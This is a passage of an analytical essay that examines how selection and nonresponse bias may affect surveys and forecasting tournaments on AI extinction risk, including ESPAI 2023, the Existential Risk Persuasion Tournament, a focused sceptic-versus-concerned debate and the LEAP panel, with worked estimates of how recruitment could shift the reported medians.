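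A correlation this weak matters here because the second formula divides by the average reply probability, which is small. At a 15 percent response rate, a correlation of 0.14 raises the share of worried people from 23 to 38 percent. At 60 percent, the same correlation would raise the share from 23 to about 28 percent. This difference is probably the best argument for the journals' thresholds, although it assumes that the correlation stays the same when more people reply.

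Neither side had much direct evidence about the nonrespondents. Lilly's impression that many AI researchers are unconcerned came from conversations with two computer science professors, and Grace asked why that should be a less biased source than the survey. Her question is fair, because two friends are a much smaller sample than the survey's 2,778 respondents, and friends are not a random sample. Grace and colleagues did check for bias in who took part, and they report finding none that would change the results much.

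### When selection is harmless

People who are much more willing than others to reply don't necessarily have unusual opinions. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML to paid interviews about AI. By Gates's recollection, usually fewer than 5 percent replied. Those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help or earn the money. The email didn't mention AI safety, though it included a sample question about the largest benefits and risks of AI.

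How much could sociability distort such a sample? Suppose half the researchers are sociable and 8 percent of them reply, while only 1 percent of the others do. If 38 percent of both groups are worried about AI, then 38 percent of the respondents will be too, despite the eightfold difference in reply rates. Now suppose sociable researchers are a little more worried, at 42 percent compared with 34. The share among respondents is then

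(8 × 0.42 + 1 × 0.34) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.41

The true share is still 38 percent, so the bias is about three points. Very strong selection on sociability has the same effect as weak selection on worry itself, with a *k* of about 1.14. This supports Christiano's view that indirect selection seldom biases results much. By contrast, attendance at the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied depended on something very close to the answer, and the audience's median estimate before the talk was between 40 and 60 percent.

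Survey researchers expect nonresponse to cause error when a survey's topic influences people's decision to take part. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* describes an experiment that tested whether people reply more readily to surveys on subjects that interest them, and whether money weakens that tendency. The experiment used five topics, samples from five populations and two levels of payment.

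*Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* reviews past research in which interest in a survey's topic made people more likely to take part. It also describes an experiment in which researchers got more replies when they didn't reveal that the survey was about politics, a topic many people might find dull. If these patterns hold for AI researchers, ESPAI's vague invitation and $50 payment should both have reduced how much interest in the topic affected who replied.

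Interest in the future of AI can come from hope as well as worry. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases has as much reason to open the survey as someone who expects it to kill everyone. If both kinds of people were more likely to reply, ESPAI would have too many extreme answers in both directions, and the effect on the median would be hard to predict.

### Comparing one survey with the next

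Christiano pointed out that nonresponse distorts comparisons over time less than it distorts the results of a single survey. If worried researchers are always 1.5 times as likely to reply, each survey overstates their share, but a fall in the measured share from one year to the next still reflects a real change.

This works only if *k* stays the same. The share of ESPAI respondents who answered 10 percent or more fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, which means the odds fell from 0.92 to 0.61, a ratio of 1.5. If *k* was 1.5 times as large in 2022 as in 2023, selection alone could explain the whole fall.

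*k* may have changed between the two surveys. ChatGPT came out in that time and brought AI risk to much wider attention. The payments also differed. Grace says the organisers tried offering $100 in 2022 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Only 73 percent of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, compared with 95 percent in 2023, so the 2022 answers may also depend on who was willing to keep going.

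## Were worried researchers more likely to answer the AI Impacts surveys?

Several critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer ESPAI 2023, because the subject interested them or because they recognised the survey's organisers. If researchers who saw at least a 5 percent risk were more than about 1.4 times as likely as others to answer, the survey's median is too high.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presented the critics' case after the results made headlines in January 2024. It reported that AI Impacts had received money from two funders of effective altruist causes, Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers thought this might have influenced the questions. It also quoted three researchers who had been invited to take the survey.

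Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the survey after reading the questions. He objected that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the email invitation because she generally ignores strangers' requests for extra work. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted taking part because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

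Only Dietterich's refusal would have pushed the results up, assuming he would have given a low probability. Van Erven's answers are in the data. Mitchell would probably have ignored a survey on any subject, so her absence matters only if people who get a lot of email see the risk differently. We need to know how many of the people who didn't reply were like Dietterich.

### What could people tell from the invitation?

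Grace and colleagues deliberately kept the invitation vague, so anyone who knew nothing else about the survey had little reason to expect questions about extinction.

Some recipients did know more. The emails named some of the organisers and their affiliations (AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn), and linked to earlier surveys. AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that the links revealed little. The abstract of the 2016 paper covers only when AI might reach various milestones, and the web page about the 2022 survey doesn't mention extinction until well down the page. But many recipients wouldn't have needed the links. The 2016 survey's paper was the 16th most discussed research paper in the world in 2017, and many researchers had taken one of the earlier surveys.

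In 2022 Grace tried different senders for the invitations. Some carried the logo of Oxford, AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival) or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about AI. Others carried a combination of logos or none. Every version had a response rate of 8 or 9 percent before reminders. The rates varied more when she changed the affiliations in the email, but in no sensible pattern. They were especially high when the email named Oxford alone and especially low when it named Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute.

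Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, since she sent small batches and changed other parts of the email at the same time. Similar response rates don't prove that similar people replied. A MIRI logo might attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptical ones, which would change the answers without changing the rate. To detect that, she would have had to compare the risk estimates from each batch, and the batches were probably too small for a useful comparison.

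The 2016 survey is better evidence. AI Impacts was almost unknown then and MIRI was much less famous, yet the survey had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 survey and the same 5 percent median for an extremely bad outcome. If recognition had a large effect, the median should have risen as the organisers became better known, unless researchers in general were becoming less worried. Few respondents seem to have recognised Grace either. In the 2024 survey, four people mentioned her first name in written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her.

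Funding could affect who answers a survey, since recipients might recognise a funder and decide on that basis whether to reply. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey, but Grace and colleagues don't mention them among the clues in the emails, so most recipients would have had to look up who funded it or know already.

The organisers might also design a survey to please their funders. Grace replies in the FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so they have little need to please anyone. She adds that much of the funding went to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias if they wanted to create it. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

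Her reply is fairly convincing about recruitment, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's complaint. A question that leads people towards a worrying answer would distort the result even if the sample were perfectly representative.

### Did the payment attract different people?

The $50 payment works out at nearly $190 an hour. The organisers also invited questions before the survey opened, discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back, and sent at least four reminders. They hoped these efforts would bring in people of all opinions.

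The pilot that compared paid and unpaid invitations could have helped to answer the critics. If the unpaid respondents had been more worried than the paid ones, that would have suggested that interest in the subject leads people to respond when they aren't offered money.

Grace and colleagues report how the payment affected the response rate but not how it affected the answers. Comparing the answers would have been imprecise anyway, because with 100 replies in each group, the difference in the share answering 5 percent or more would have had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

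Offering more money might not have raised the response rate, judging by Grace's remark about the $100 offer in 2022. In the forum discussion of the results that AI Impacts posted, the commenter lilly doubted that the offer had lowered the response rate and asked whether the drop was statistically significant. Grace changed several parts of the invitation that year, so the safest conclusion is that doubling the fee had no obvious benefit.

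Payment can also skew a sample, because $50 matters more to some people than to others. Lilly suggested that respondents probably earned less than nonrespondents, and so would tend to be younger and to work in academia rather than industry. The organisers had data on this.

### Comparing respondents with nonrespondents

Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They used public information to work out each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year, and sector (industry or academia), guessing where they had to.

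| Group | How well the group was represented |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the base rate |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the base rate |

Of everyone on the list, 15 percent replied. Comparing respondents with nonrespondents gives similar numbers to comparing them with the whole list, because nonrespondents make up most of the list. If industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, they were about 65 percent as likely to reply as the average person on the list, which means roughly 10 percent of them replied.

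Lilly and Mitchell were therefore right that the survey attracted too many academics and junior researchers. The figure for women is less certain. About one in ten people on the list were women, so the samples probably contained only about 24 women who replied and 59 who didn't. With so few women, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 42 to 104 percent, so women may have been as likely to reply as men.

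Researchers usually address such imbalances by weighting the answers, which one commenter on the forum post asked for. Unlike Pew, AI Impacts could at least weight its respondents to match its own list, since the sample of nonrespondents shows roughly who was missing.

Weighting would hardly change the 5 percent median, though. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both industry and academia, which means at least half the researchers in each group answered 5 percent or more. The same would be true of any mixture of the two groups, so giving industry researchers' answers more weight can't bring the overall median below 5 percent, however badly the survey underrepresented them.

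The same is true of citations. Suppose a fifth of the respondents had at least 1,000 citations. We know that 59.0 percent of highly cited respondents answered 5 percent or more, compared with 57.8 percent of all respondents, so the share among the rest must have been about 57.5 percent. Highly cited authors were 69 percent as likely to reply as the base rate, so they would make up about 29 percent of the list. The weighted share is then

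0.29 × 59.0 + 0.71 × 57.5 ≈ 57.9 percent

The correction is a tenth of a percentage point.

Gender could make more difference, because women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. If women made up 6.6 percent of the respondents and 10 percent of the nonrespondents, they were about 9.5 percent of the list. In the most extreme case, no woman answered 5 percent or more, so 61.9 percent of the men did. After weighting to match the list, the share of people answering 5 percent or more would be 0.905 × 61.9, or 56 percent, and the median would still be at least 5 percent.

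Correcting for region would probably raise the risk estimates, because people in Asia were less likely to reply, and the median answer to the questions about extinction was higher among respondents who had studied there.

So the imbalances in these traits probably didn't inflate the median. But weighting treats people who didn't respond as if they had the same opinions as respondents with the same traits, which may be wrong.

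Suppose half the academics and half the industry researchers are worried. Among academics, 24 percent of the worried and 12 percent of the others reply. In industry, the rates are 12 and 6 percent. Academics are then overrepresented, and weighting can correct that. But two thirds of the respondents in each group are worried, so the weighted estimate is still two thirds, when the true share is half.

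### People who left partway

Views about risk could also have influenced the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. Dietterich may be one of them. AI Impacts points out that they could see only the first three pages without answering, and that only the third mentioned human extinction, so many probably left before seeing it.

AI Impacts concludes that the scope for bias here is small. In the worst case it would be just large enough to matter. About 1,563 of the 2,704 people who answered the question about extremely bad outcomes gave 5 percent or more. If all 492 who left would have given less, the share would have been

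1,563 ÷ (2,704 + 492) ≈ 0.49

and the median would have been below 5 percent. But this needs nearly all of them to have had the same view. If some of the 492 left for unrelated reasons and would have answered like the other respondents, then about 430 of them, or 88 percent, would still have had to be people with low estimates. That is hard to believe when most could have left because they were busy or bored.

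There was even less room for bias among people who started answering, because 95 percent of them finished. For the extinction questions, which came near the end, AI Impacts considers a pessimistic case in which the least worried 5 percent of respondents never got that far and the least worried 5 percent of the rest skipped the question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is 5 percent, the same as the recorded median.

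AI Impacts also infers from the low dropout rate that few people avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction. If many had, others should have quit when they reached those questions, and hardly anyone did. This is some evidence, but people who have already answered several pages and will get $50 at the end have good reasons to continue through questions they dislike. Van Erven objected strongly to the extinction questions and still took part.

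Dropout was a bigger problem in 2022. That year AI Impacts counted 738 responses, including partial ones, but the question about extremely bad outcomes got only 559 answers, of which 48 percent were 10 percent or higher. If everyone who had left by then would have given a lower answer, the share would have been

0.48 × 559 ÷ 738 ≈ 0.36

This is slightly below the 38 percent recorded in 2023, so in the worst case, dropout could explain all of the apparent fall in worry between the two surveys.

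### Removing the most interested respondents

AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part. Some know about the survey and are enthusiastic about it, and a handful wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received their invitations. Could the extra responses from this group explain the 5 percent median?

We can test this by removing the 10.3 percent of respondents who had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The survey explained that answer as "This has been a particular interest of mine", so nearly all safety specialists should have chosen it. Even if every one of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, the share among everyone else would be

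(57.8 − 10.3) ÷ (100 − 10.3) ≈ 0.53

The median would therefore stay at 5 percent or above without them. Removing them all is a harsh test, because any fair sample of AI researchers would include some people with a strong interest in the subject. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about 5.4 percent of the list, and the corrected share of answers at 5 percent or more would be between 55 and 56 percent. The median would fall below 5 percent only if we removed 15.6 percent of the respondents, all of whom answered 5 percent or more.

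The test supports the claim that the typical respondent gave about 5 percent, but the mean and the share who gave at least a 10 percent chance could depend more on the most interested group. If everyone in that group gave at least 10 percent, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so from 38 to 31 percent. If their average answer was 30 percent, the mean for the rest would be 6.6 percent instead of 9.

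The organisers also compared respondents by how much they had thought about the subject. On the questions about extinction, the median was 5 percent among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", and 9 percent among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". AI Impacts argues that people who have hardly ever thought about AI's social impacts are unlikely to take a 15-minute survey because of that subject, and are less likely to have heard of the survey or its authors. Their median is the same as the overall median, so enthusiasts can't be responsible for the overall figure.

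That argument is persuasive, but two groups with the same median of 5 percent can still differ a lot, because the answers cluster at round numbers. Suppose 51 percent of one group answered 5 percent or more and 20 percent answered 10 percent or more, while in another group the shares were 80 and 49 percent. Both groups could have a median of exactly 5 percent, even though the second is far more worried.

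Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference, which doesn't fit their other results. In this comparison, 71 percent of the people who had thought a lot about social impacts gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little about them. That would put the first group's median above 10 percent, but elsewhere the paper gives it as 5 percent.

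The totals don't add up either. The two groups would include about 1,000 people with answers above 10 percent. Only about 1,030 respondents in the survey gave 10 percent or more, which leaves about 30 among the roughly 970 who had thought about the subject a moderate amount. The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same numbers, so the error was there before the journal published the paper. Anyone quoting the 71 percent should first check it against the survey's public data.

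### People who refused because of their views

Removing enthusiasts can't make up for sceptics who never replied. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link where they could quickly explain why they didn't want to take part. It had invited tens of thousands of researchers, and 12 used the link. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they worried such research would lead to support for slowing AI down, or would let "long-term" risks draw attention away from "systemic problems".

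Grace says this tiny poll suggests that such motives might account for something like 10 percent of nonrespondents. She thinks that is unlikely, and that the effect on the results would be small even if it were true. We can check the second point. Suppose a share *f* of the nonrespondents refused because of their views and would all have answered below 5 percent, while the other nonrespondents would have answered like the respondents. The share of the whole list at 5 percent or more would be

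(1 − 0.85*f*) × 0.578

If *f* is 10 percent, this comes to 53 percent, and Grace is right that the median would hold. But the result falls below half once *f* passes about 16 percent, and 2 out of 12 is nearly 17 percent. The 12 people weren't a random sample of nonrespondents, since people with strong objections are more likely to click a link and explain them. Even with a random sample of 12, the true share could have been anywhere from about 2 to 48 percent. Some worried researchers will also have refused, which would bias the results in the opposite direction.

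The organisers' other checks can't settle this, because they compare respondents with one another or look at nonrespondents' careers. None measures what nonrespondents think about the risk. Grace acknowledges that the survey could do more to check this, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents answer differently.

The median is therefore less vulnerable to an excess of enthusiasts than to a shortage of sceptics. The survey's broader finding is harder to overturn. Even if one in six nonrespondents had refused because of their views and would have answered below 5 percent, about a third of the researchers on the list would still have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

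## How did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament find its experts?

The XPT's organisers advertised the tournament through organisations, personal contacts, blogs and social media, then chose among the people who applied. Nobody knows how many experts heard about the tournament and decided not to apply, so it has no response rate. AI Impacts, by contrast, started from a list of authors, so it knows exactly whom it invited to take its surveys.

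The tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a long interview with one of the organisers, describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and other catastrophes, plus a random subset of 45 shorter-term questions. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

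### The call for experts

According to the tournament's full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the organisers contacted organisations working on existential risk, relevant university departments, and research laboratories at universities and companies. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Karger adds that they asked professional contacts to forward the invitation to experts they knew, so the XPT's experts are partly a referral sample.

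One public call for participants appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The organisers wanted people who had studied existential risks, formally or informally, and who could spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. They promised between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how active and accurate each participant was.

The first line of this call made its subject clear, whereas ESPAI's emails barely hinted at extinction. The first reason listed for taking part was the chance to improve society's understanding of matters that could affect many future generations. The call also included an endorsement from the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. This was a sensible way to find people who would work on such questions for months, but it must have meant that interest in existential risk, and probably concern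 about it, strongly influenced who applied.

About 500 people applied to take part in the tournament. Two analysts independently classified them by their publications and work history, and a third settled any disagreements after a group discussion. The organisers then offered places to the applicants with the most expertise.

The 80 experts consisted of 32 on AI, 15 "general" experts on long-run risks to humanity, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate change. Karger explains that the organisers wanted the number of experts on each topic to be roughly proportional to the number of questions about it. The 40 percent share of AI experts therefore reflects the number of AI questions rather than the size of the field. This mix can affect any figure that combines all the experts, such as their median of 6 percent for extinction from any cause by 2100.

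The report says the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students in synthetic biology and researchers at think tanks. It counts 12 biological experts, while Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, counts 14. Of those 14, eight were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors and one was a professor, with some people in more than one role. The institute keeps where participants worked confidential, so outsiders can't check how senior the AI experts were.

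Karger calls the experts "in many ways" a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach and willing to take part. He says the recruitment was "somewhat ad hoc" and that the experts may have been younger than the word "expert" suggests. He would have preferred to draw them from 2,000 people selected in a specific way, and he mentions Grace's surveys as an example of work that starts from a defined group.

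### How the superforecasters came in

The tournament recruited its superforecasters separately, with help from Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Williams explains that each had either been labeled a superforecaster in a 2015 study or done very well in the company's later tournaments.

The organisers approached many superforecasters personally and posted on a forum that superforecasters use. Three people told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks, and they would rather read books or do crosswords. The superforecasters who signed up may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

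Including the three missing sceptics would hardly have changed the median forecast. With 89 forecasts ranked from lowest to highest, the median is the 45th, and adding three very low ones would have moved it only to between the 43rd and 44th. But others may have declined for the same reason without saying so.

Karger suspects that selection could have worked the other way among experts, because those most worried about AI or pandemics may have wanted to spend their time reducing the danger instead of forecasting it. If he is right about both groups, the tournament's results overstate how worried superforecasters are and understate how worried experts are, so the true gap between them is wider than the measured one.

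Karger isn't very concerned about this bias among the experts, because their estimates are similar to earlier ones in the literature. But the earlier estimates he found came from a survey that people had filled in quickly at a conference, and from reports that each gave one person's opinion. Those people may have been just as unusual as the XPT's experts, so the similarity is only weak reassurance and can't show that the XPT's experts were typical.

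Some participants doubted that the organisers had been strict about who counted as a superforecaster. One believed they had been counted as one without having a superforecaster's record, which the institute's definition should have prevented. Another was baffled by some of their teammates' answers. Most usernames were also anonymous, so participants couldn't easily tell who belonged to which group.

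### What can 32 AI experts establish?

These are each group's median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They reflect participants' own beliefs, which the organisers collected separately from predictions of what others would say and did not reward for accuracy.

| Group | People recruited | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological experts | 24 | 2% |
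| AI experts | 32 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 15 | 4.75% |

The AI experts' median has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 10 percent. The top of that range is 20 times the bottom, a larger ratio than the eightfold gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

The interval is wide because the group is small and its members disagreed. For 32 answers from a random sample, the standard 95 percent interval for the median runs from the 11th lowest answer to the 11th highest. If the report's interval is close to that, about a third of the AI experts put the risk at half a percent or less, and about a third put it at 10 percent or more.

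A few recruits can change a median like this considerably. Suppose all 32 AI experts answered, and the 11th lowest answer was 0.49 percent and the 11th highest was 10 percent. If the organisers had accepted 11 more AI experts who all answered below 0.49 percent, the median of the 43 answers would have been the 22nd lowest, which is 0.49 percent. If the 11 had all answered above 10 percent, the median would have been 10 percent. Eleven is few compared with the 500 people who applied, though a real group of 11 would seldom be so one-sided.

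The 32 still show that AI specialists who spend months on the question can arrive at an estimate of several percent, and other people can examine the explanations they wrote. The interval for their median lies just above the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

But we can't infer from these 32 people what AI researchers in general believe. Like Pew's margin of error, the interval measures chance variation in random sampling, but these people volunteered in response to a call about existential risk. We also can't reliably rank the tournament's expert groups. With 12 people, the interval for the median runs from the third lowest answer to the third highest, so the differences between 2, 3 and 4.75 percent could easily be chance.

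It is also unclear how much these experts knew about AI. Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. Astral Codex Ten speculates that some of the AI experts worked on things like robot arms and hadn't heard the arguments about extinction. If so, the experts' estimates might be too low because too few of them knew the subject. Other critics worry instead that too many of the experts came from a movement already convinced that AI is dangerous.

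### How much did effective altruism matter?

About 42 percent of the experts (roughly 34 of 80) had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters (roughly 8 of 89). In the year before the tournament, 44 percent of the experts and 11 percent of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk.

Meetup attendance is a crude measure. One visit doesn't make someone an effective altruist, and a person already worried about AI might go to a meetup for that reason. People can also pick up the movement's ideas without attending a meetup. Karger remembers experts who said they had based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by Toby Ord, another of the movement's founders.

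The institute doesn't appear to have published the forecasts split by meetup attendance or by hours of previous work. A split by attendance would show whether AI experts without ties to the movement also saw far more risk than the superforecasters. If so, those ties couldn't be the main reason for the gap. If they instead gave about 0.4 percent, as the superforecasters did, the 3 percent median would largely reflect how many meetup attendees the organisers admitted.

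The published numbers are compatible with both. Suppose 13 of the 32 AI experts had attended a meetup, about the same share as among all the experts, and suppose again that the 11th lowest answer was 0.49 percent. If the 13 gave the highest answers, the median of the other 19 would be the 10th lowest answer, which is at most 0.49 percent. If 9 of the 13 were in the upper half, the median of the rest would probably lie between 0.49 and 3 percent. If attendance were unrelated to people's answers, the median would stay at about 3 percent.

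Comparing 13 people with 19 would be very noisy, so it would make sense to include all the experts, roughly 34 who had attended and 46 who hadn't. The comparison would show how much the median depends on the share of attendees in the sample. Readers need to know that even though a clear difference wouldn't prove that the movement had changed anyone's mind, since worried people may have sought it out.

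The nuclear and biological experts' forecasts are an indirect clue that recruitment may have affected the results. These experts had no special knowledge of AI, yet their median probability for AI-caused extinction was about five times the superforecasters' and much closer to the AI experts'. AI expertise can't easily explain that, but the nuclear and biological experts had come through the same recruitment channels as the AI experts.

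Another possible explanation is a general belief that the world is fragile. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Karger thinks such a belief may explain this pattern, but he notes that the risks could also be connected, for example if better AI made it easier to design a pathogen.

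The experts' greater pessimism didn't extend to extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which their median of 0.004 percent was almost the same as the superforecasters'. Karger takes this as evidence against the idea that experts are worse at handling small probabilities. The similarity doesn't rule out an effect of recruitment, because a call aimed at people who study existential risk would mostly attract those who worry about dangers that humans create.

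The institute accepts that its recruitment probably affected how concerned its group of biological experts was. A reader asked whether the organisers had reached people who worried about catastrophe more than the typical specialist does. In a reply posted under the article by Williams, the institute said that several of its recruitment channels were close to effective altruism or directly about existential risk, so it expected its biological experts to be more concerned than, say, people at the Global Health Security Conference. It added that nobody had a clear idea of what a proper sampling frame for the field would look like, and it changed the article's description of the group from "may not be" representative to "is unlikely to be" representative.

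The AI experts came through the same kinds of channels, so the same expectation should apply to them. It may apply less strongly, because the organisers also approached company and university laboratories, where researchers have many reasons to work on AI besides concern about extinction. We can't tell whether it does without knowing how many AI experts came through each channel.

### Time, money and dropout

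Three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks is 36 to 48 hours, and Karger puts the total at about 50. At 50 hours, the promised payments come to between $40 and $200 an hour. ESPAI paid nearly $190 an hour, but for only about 15 minutes per person.

Pay of $40 an hour attracts many graduate students but means little to a senior researcher at an AI company. This could help explain why graduate students made up more than half of the biological experts.

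Some participants described their motivation in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One found the tournament a drag at times but kept going because they felt committed, believed forecasting was valuable and wanted the money. Another gradually lost motivation because everything took so long. A single forecast about pandemics took this person about 90 minutes, and teammates often took more than a week to give feedback.

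Many experts dropped out before the tournament ended. A commenter on the announcement gives dropout rates of 19 percent for superforecasters and 51 percent for experts. The counts in the article by Williams fit those rates. All 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament and 73 completed the one after it, a loss of 18 percent. The number of biological experts fell from 14 to 7.

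The same commenter suggests that spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for a scientist with a full-time job. The experts who agreed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so quicker to accept arguments that AI could end humanity. To test this, the commenter proposed giving participants a personality test and recruiting academics in unrelated fields as a comparison group.

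This is plausible, but the dropout rate is weak evidence for it. Experts could have left because they were busier than superforecasters. The proposed comparison group would be more informative. If academics from unrelated fields also gave high estimates after agreeing to join such a project, willingness to take part would explain some of the apparent effect of expertise.

Karger considers the dropout a serious problem for measuring whether debate changed people's minds. He is less worried about the final medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and he thinks those who left wouldn't have changed theirs much either. But the two groups may have held different views to begin with. Suppose half the experts were worried at the start, and 59 percent of the worried ones stayed compared with 39 percent of the others. Overall, 49 percent would have stayed, as the commenter's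 figure implies, and the worried share would have risen from 50 to 60 percent without anyone changing their mind.

The organisers could check this by comparing the first-stage forecasts of the people who left with those of the people who stayed. They may also be able to check whether the screening raised or lowered the experts' estimates, because the form for people who responded to the public call asked about their views on existential risk. The institute could compare the answers of the applicants it accepted with those of the applicants it turned down, although this wouldn't cover people who ignored the call.

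### Why debate didn't remove the effect of selection

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, despite the prizes for persuading others. This stability does not by itself show that their forecasts are sound.

But the organisers' choice of experts matters more because the forecasts were stable. If debate had brought everyone to about 1 percent, regardless of their initial beliefs, a different set of experts would probably have ended up near there too.

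Better debate might have shifted opinions more. McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly over the 59 questions, because the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 each and encouraged them to look at more. Other participants blamed the slow written exchanges, the large anonymous teams and people's loyalty to their own side. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

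The institute later tried a more focused debate, with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics came from the XPT, and nine of them were superforecasters. The organisers found the concerned participants by asking for recommendations from people in the EA community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant about 30. Karger thinks the two groups largely understood each other's arguments by the end.

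After about eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the two sides had still barely moved towards each other. Their initial median estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.1 and 25 percent. The organisers had deliberately created that gap by choosing people for their views.

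## How did later forecasting panels recruit, and did the results change?

For its focused debate on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people based on their opinions. For LEAP, the panel it launched in June 2025, it went back to inviting people from lists and recorded who accepted.

### Choosing people because they disagree

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the organisers chose sceptics from XPT participants who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1 percent, picking those who had argued their forecasts well and seemed cooperative. For the concerned group, the organisers used recommendations from Open Philanthropy and also searched for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew about AI. They invited people they expected to put that chance above 10 percent.

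The question was now about "existential catastrophe", which included a collapse lasting at least a million years as well as extinction.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| 11 concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited a reason unrelated to the debate, that governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typo.

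Choosing people by opinion is a sound way to study a disagreement, but it doesn't show how widespread each opinion is. Similarly, medical researchers who compare 100 people who have a rare disease with 100 who don't can learn what the patients have in common, but not what share of the population has the disease.

The median for the 22 forecasters also depended on how many sceptics and concerned participants the organisers recruited. At the start, no sceptic answered above 3 percent and no concerned participant answered below 4 percent, so the median of all 22 forecasts was 3.5 percent. This is close to the 3 percent that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction, but only because the organisers made the two groups the same size. The median would have been close to 0.1 percent with 20 sceptics and two concerned participants, and close to 25 percent with two sceptics and 20 concerned participants.

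The sceptics and the concerned participants both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically important mental work by 2100 (medians of 90 and 88 percent, respectively). They also gave similar probabilities, 30 and 40 percent respectively, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, for example by halving the population. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic did not expect this until 2450. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how soon the danger will arrive.

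One weakness of the design is that most of the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were specialists. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. That could be a difference between people who worry about AI and people who don't, or between AI safety researchers and superforecasters in general. Recruiting more AI researchers who were sceptical and more superforecasters who were worried would have helped to show which.

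### How LEAP found its experts

LEAP targets the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI. The institute divided these experts into four categories and wrote rules for finding people in each. Murphy and colleagues report how many people were on the list for each category and how many completed at least one survey.

| Category | Main sources of names | On the list | Took part | Share |
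|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Highly cited AI authors, authors of top-rated conference papers, professors in leading departments | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | Highly cited authors on technology and growth, a standing panel of US economists, people at events on the economics of AI | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
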